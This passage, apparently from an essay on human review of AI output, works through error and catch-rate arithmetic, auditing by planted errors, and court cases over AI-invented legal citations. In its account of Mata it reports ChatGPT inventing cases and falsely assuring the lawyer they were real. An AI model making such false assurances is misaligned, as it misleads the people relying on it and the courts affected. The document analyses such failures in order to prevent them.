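The numbers below are illustrative and assume no more than one error per document. An organization handles 10,000 documents, 4% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. A new model then halves the error rate:

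| | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 400 | 60% | 160 |
| New model, same vigilance | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| New model, catch rate halves | 200 | 30% | 140 |
| New model, catch rate falls to a third | 200 | 20% | 160 |

If the catch rate falls to 20%, the better model does not reduce errors. People tend to monitor a reliable system less closely when they have other work to do, but no study shows that they would relax by exactly this much. The organization could also have got down to 80 errors by keeping the old model and raising the catch rate to 80%.

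The catch rate can fall even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose an organization's old model invented 300 references, of which reviewers caught 75%, and made 100 omissions, of which they caught 15%. They caught 225 + 15 = 240 of the 400 errors, or 60%. The new model invents only 100 references but still makes 100 omissions. Equally careful reviewers now catch 75 + 15 = 90 of the 200 errors, or 45%. The rate fell because omissions, which are harder to spot, rose from a quarter of the errors to half. The organization therefore needs a checklist for omissions more than it needs to make reviewers pay attention.

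Organizations should therefore measure the error rate and the catch rate separately for each type of error. They can measure the catch rate by planting errors. To find out how many real errors get through, an auditor has to recheck a large random sample of approved documents without relying on the first review. In 500 documents, the auditor would expect to find 8 errors if 160 remain overall and 4 if 80 remain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 documents, the expected numbers are 32 and 16, which are much easier to tell apart. Organizations should also record how often reviewers reject correct work, how long they take, and how much harm each type of error does, since 80 wrong drug doses are worse than 160 misspelled street names.

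### Do the labels blame the user?

Finding out why a failure happened and deciding who should answer for it are separate questions. Keeping them separate addresses a reasonable worry about the term "automation bias", which can be convenient for developers because it locates the failure in the user. A company whose chatbot invents references could blame customers for not checking them. The Nebraska court held the lawyer to her duty to verify citations without finding out where they came from. A hospital may also conclude that its doctors trust an AI's summaries too much and still hold the supplier responsible, for instance because the supplier exaggerated the product's accuracy or made the original records hard to open.

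Courts have good reason to enforce a duty to check without first establishing which failure caused an error, because invented cases also harm people who neither made nor used the AI. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports New York judge Linda Kevins's warning that such cases waste the other side's time and money and may damage the reputation of judges falsely named as their authors.

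A ruling on who is responsible for an error is a poor guide to preventing it. In the case Brinsa describes, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The ruling may have been fair, but it is not evidence that the policy and training work, and they did not prevent this error.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that invented references come from many people rather than a careless few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. When so many people make the same small mistake, better tools and checks will probably prevent more errors than punishing individuals. Sakai and colleagues likewise oppose automatic penalties, partly because authors may have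 copied a false entry from a database.

The objection is right that a company might call every incident automation bias and pay for training when it needs a better search tool. Asking whether the reviewer could have caught the error helps prevent this, because someone who has two minutes per document and no access to the original records has not shown a bias by missing an error.

### Several causes at once

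An investigator doesn't have to choose one label for an incident with several causes. They can go through all the tests, without stopping at the first "yes", and ask for each cause whether the matching safeguard would have prevented the harm by itself. In *Mata*, ChatGPT generated fake cases and false assurances that they were real, Schwartz disregarded a failed search, and LoDuca read none of the decisions. Opening every cited decision would have prevented the filing, but a log of ChatGPT's searches probably would not have.

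Organizations can also combine safeguards, provided they do not miss the same errors. If one check misses 40% of errors and another misses 30%, and their failures are independent, only 12% of errors get past both. But if the first check also misses every error the second misses, 30% get past both, and the first check adds nothing.

Different checks often miss the same errors because they rely on the same information. For example, repeated sampling should miss an error that the model makes every time, and so should a probe trained to predict the result of that sampling. Three chatbots and a web search may all lead back to the same two preprints about bixonimania. Even people who know about a fake can pass it on by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, though they soon noticed and corrected the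 mistake.

A title lookup and a careful reading are a better combination because they fail for different reasons. The lookup can fail because a database contains a false entry, but a reader who insists on seeing the full decision or paper will find nothing to open. A tired reader can miss an error, but tiredness doesn't affect the lookup. An organization can test any pair of checks by planting several kinds of errors and recording which ones get past both.
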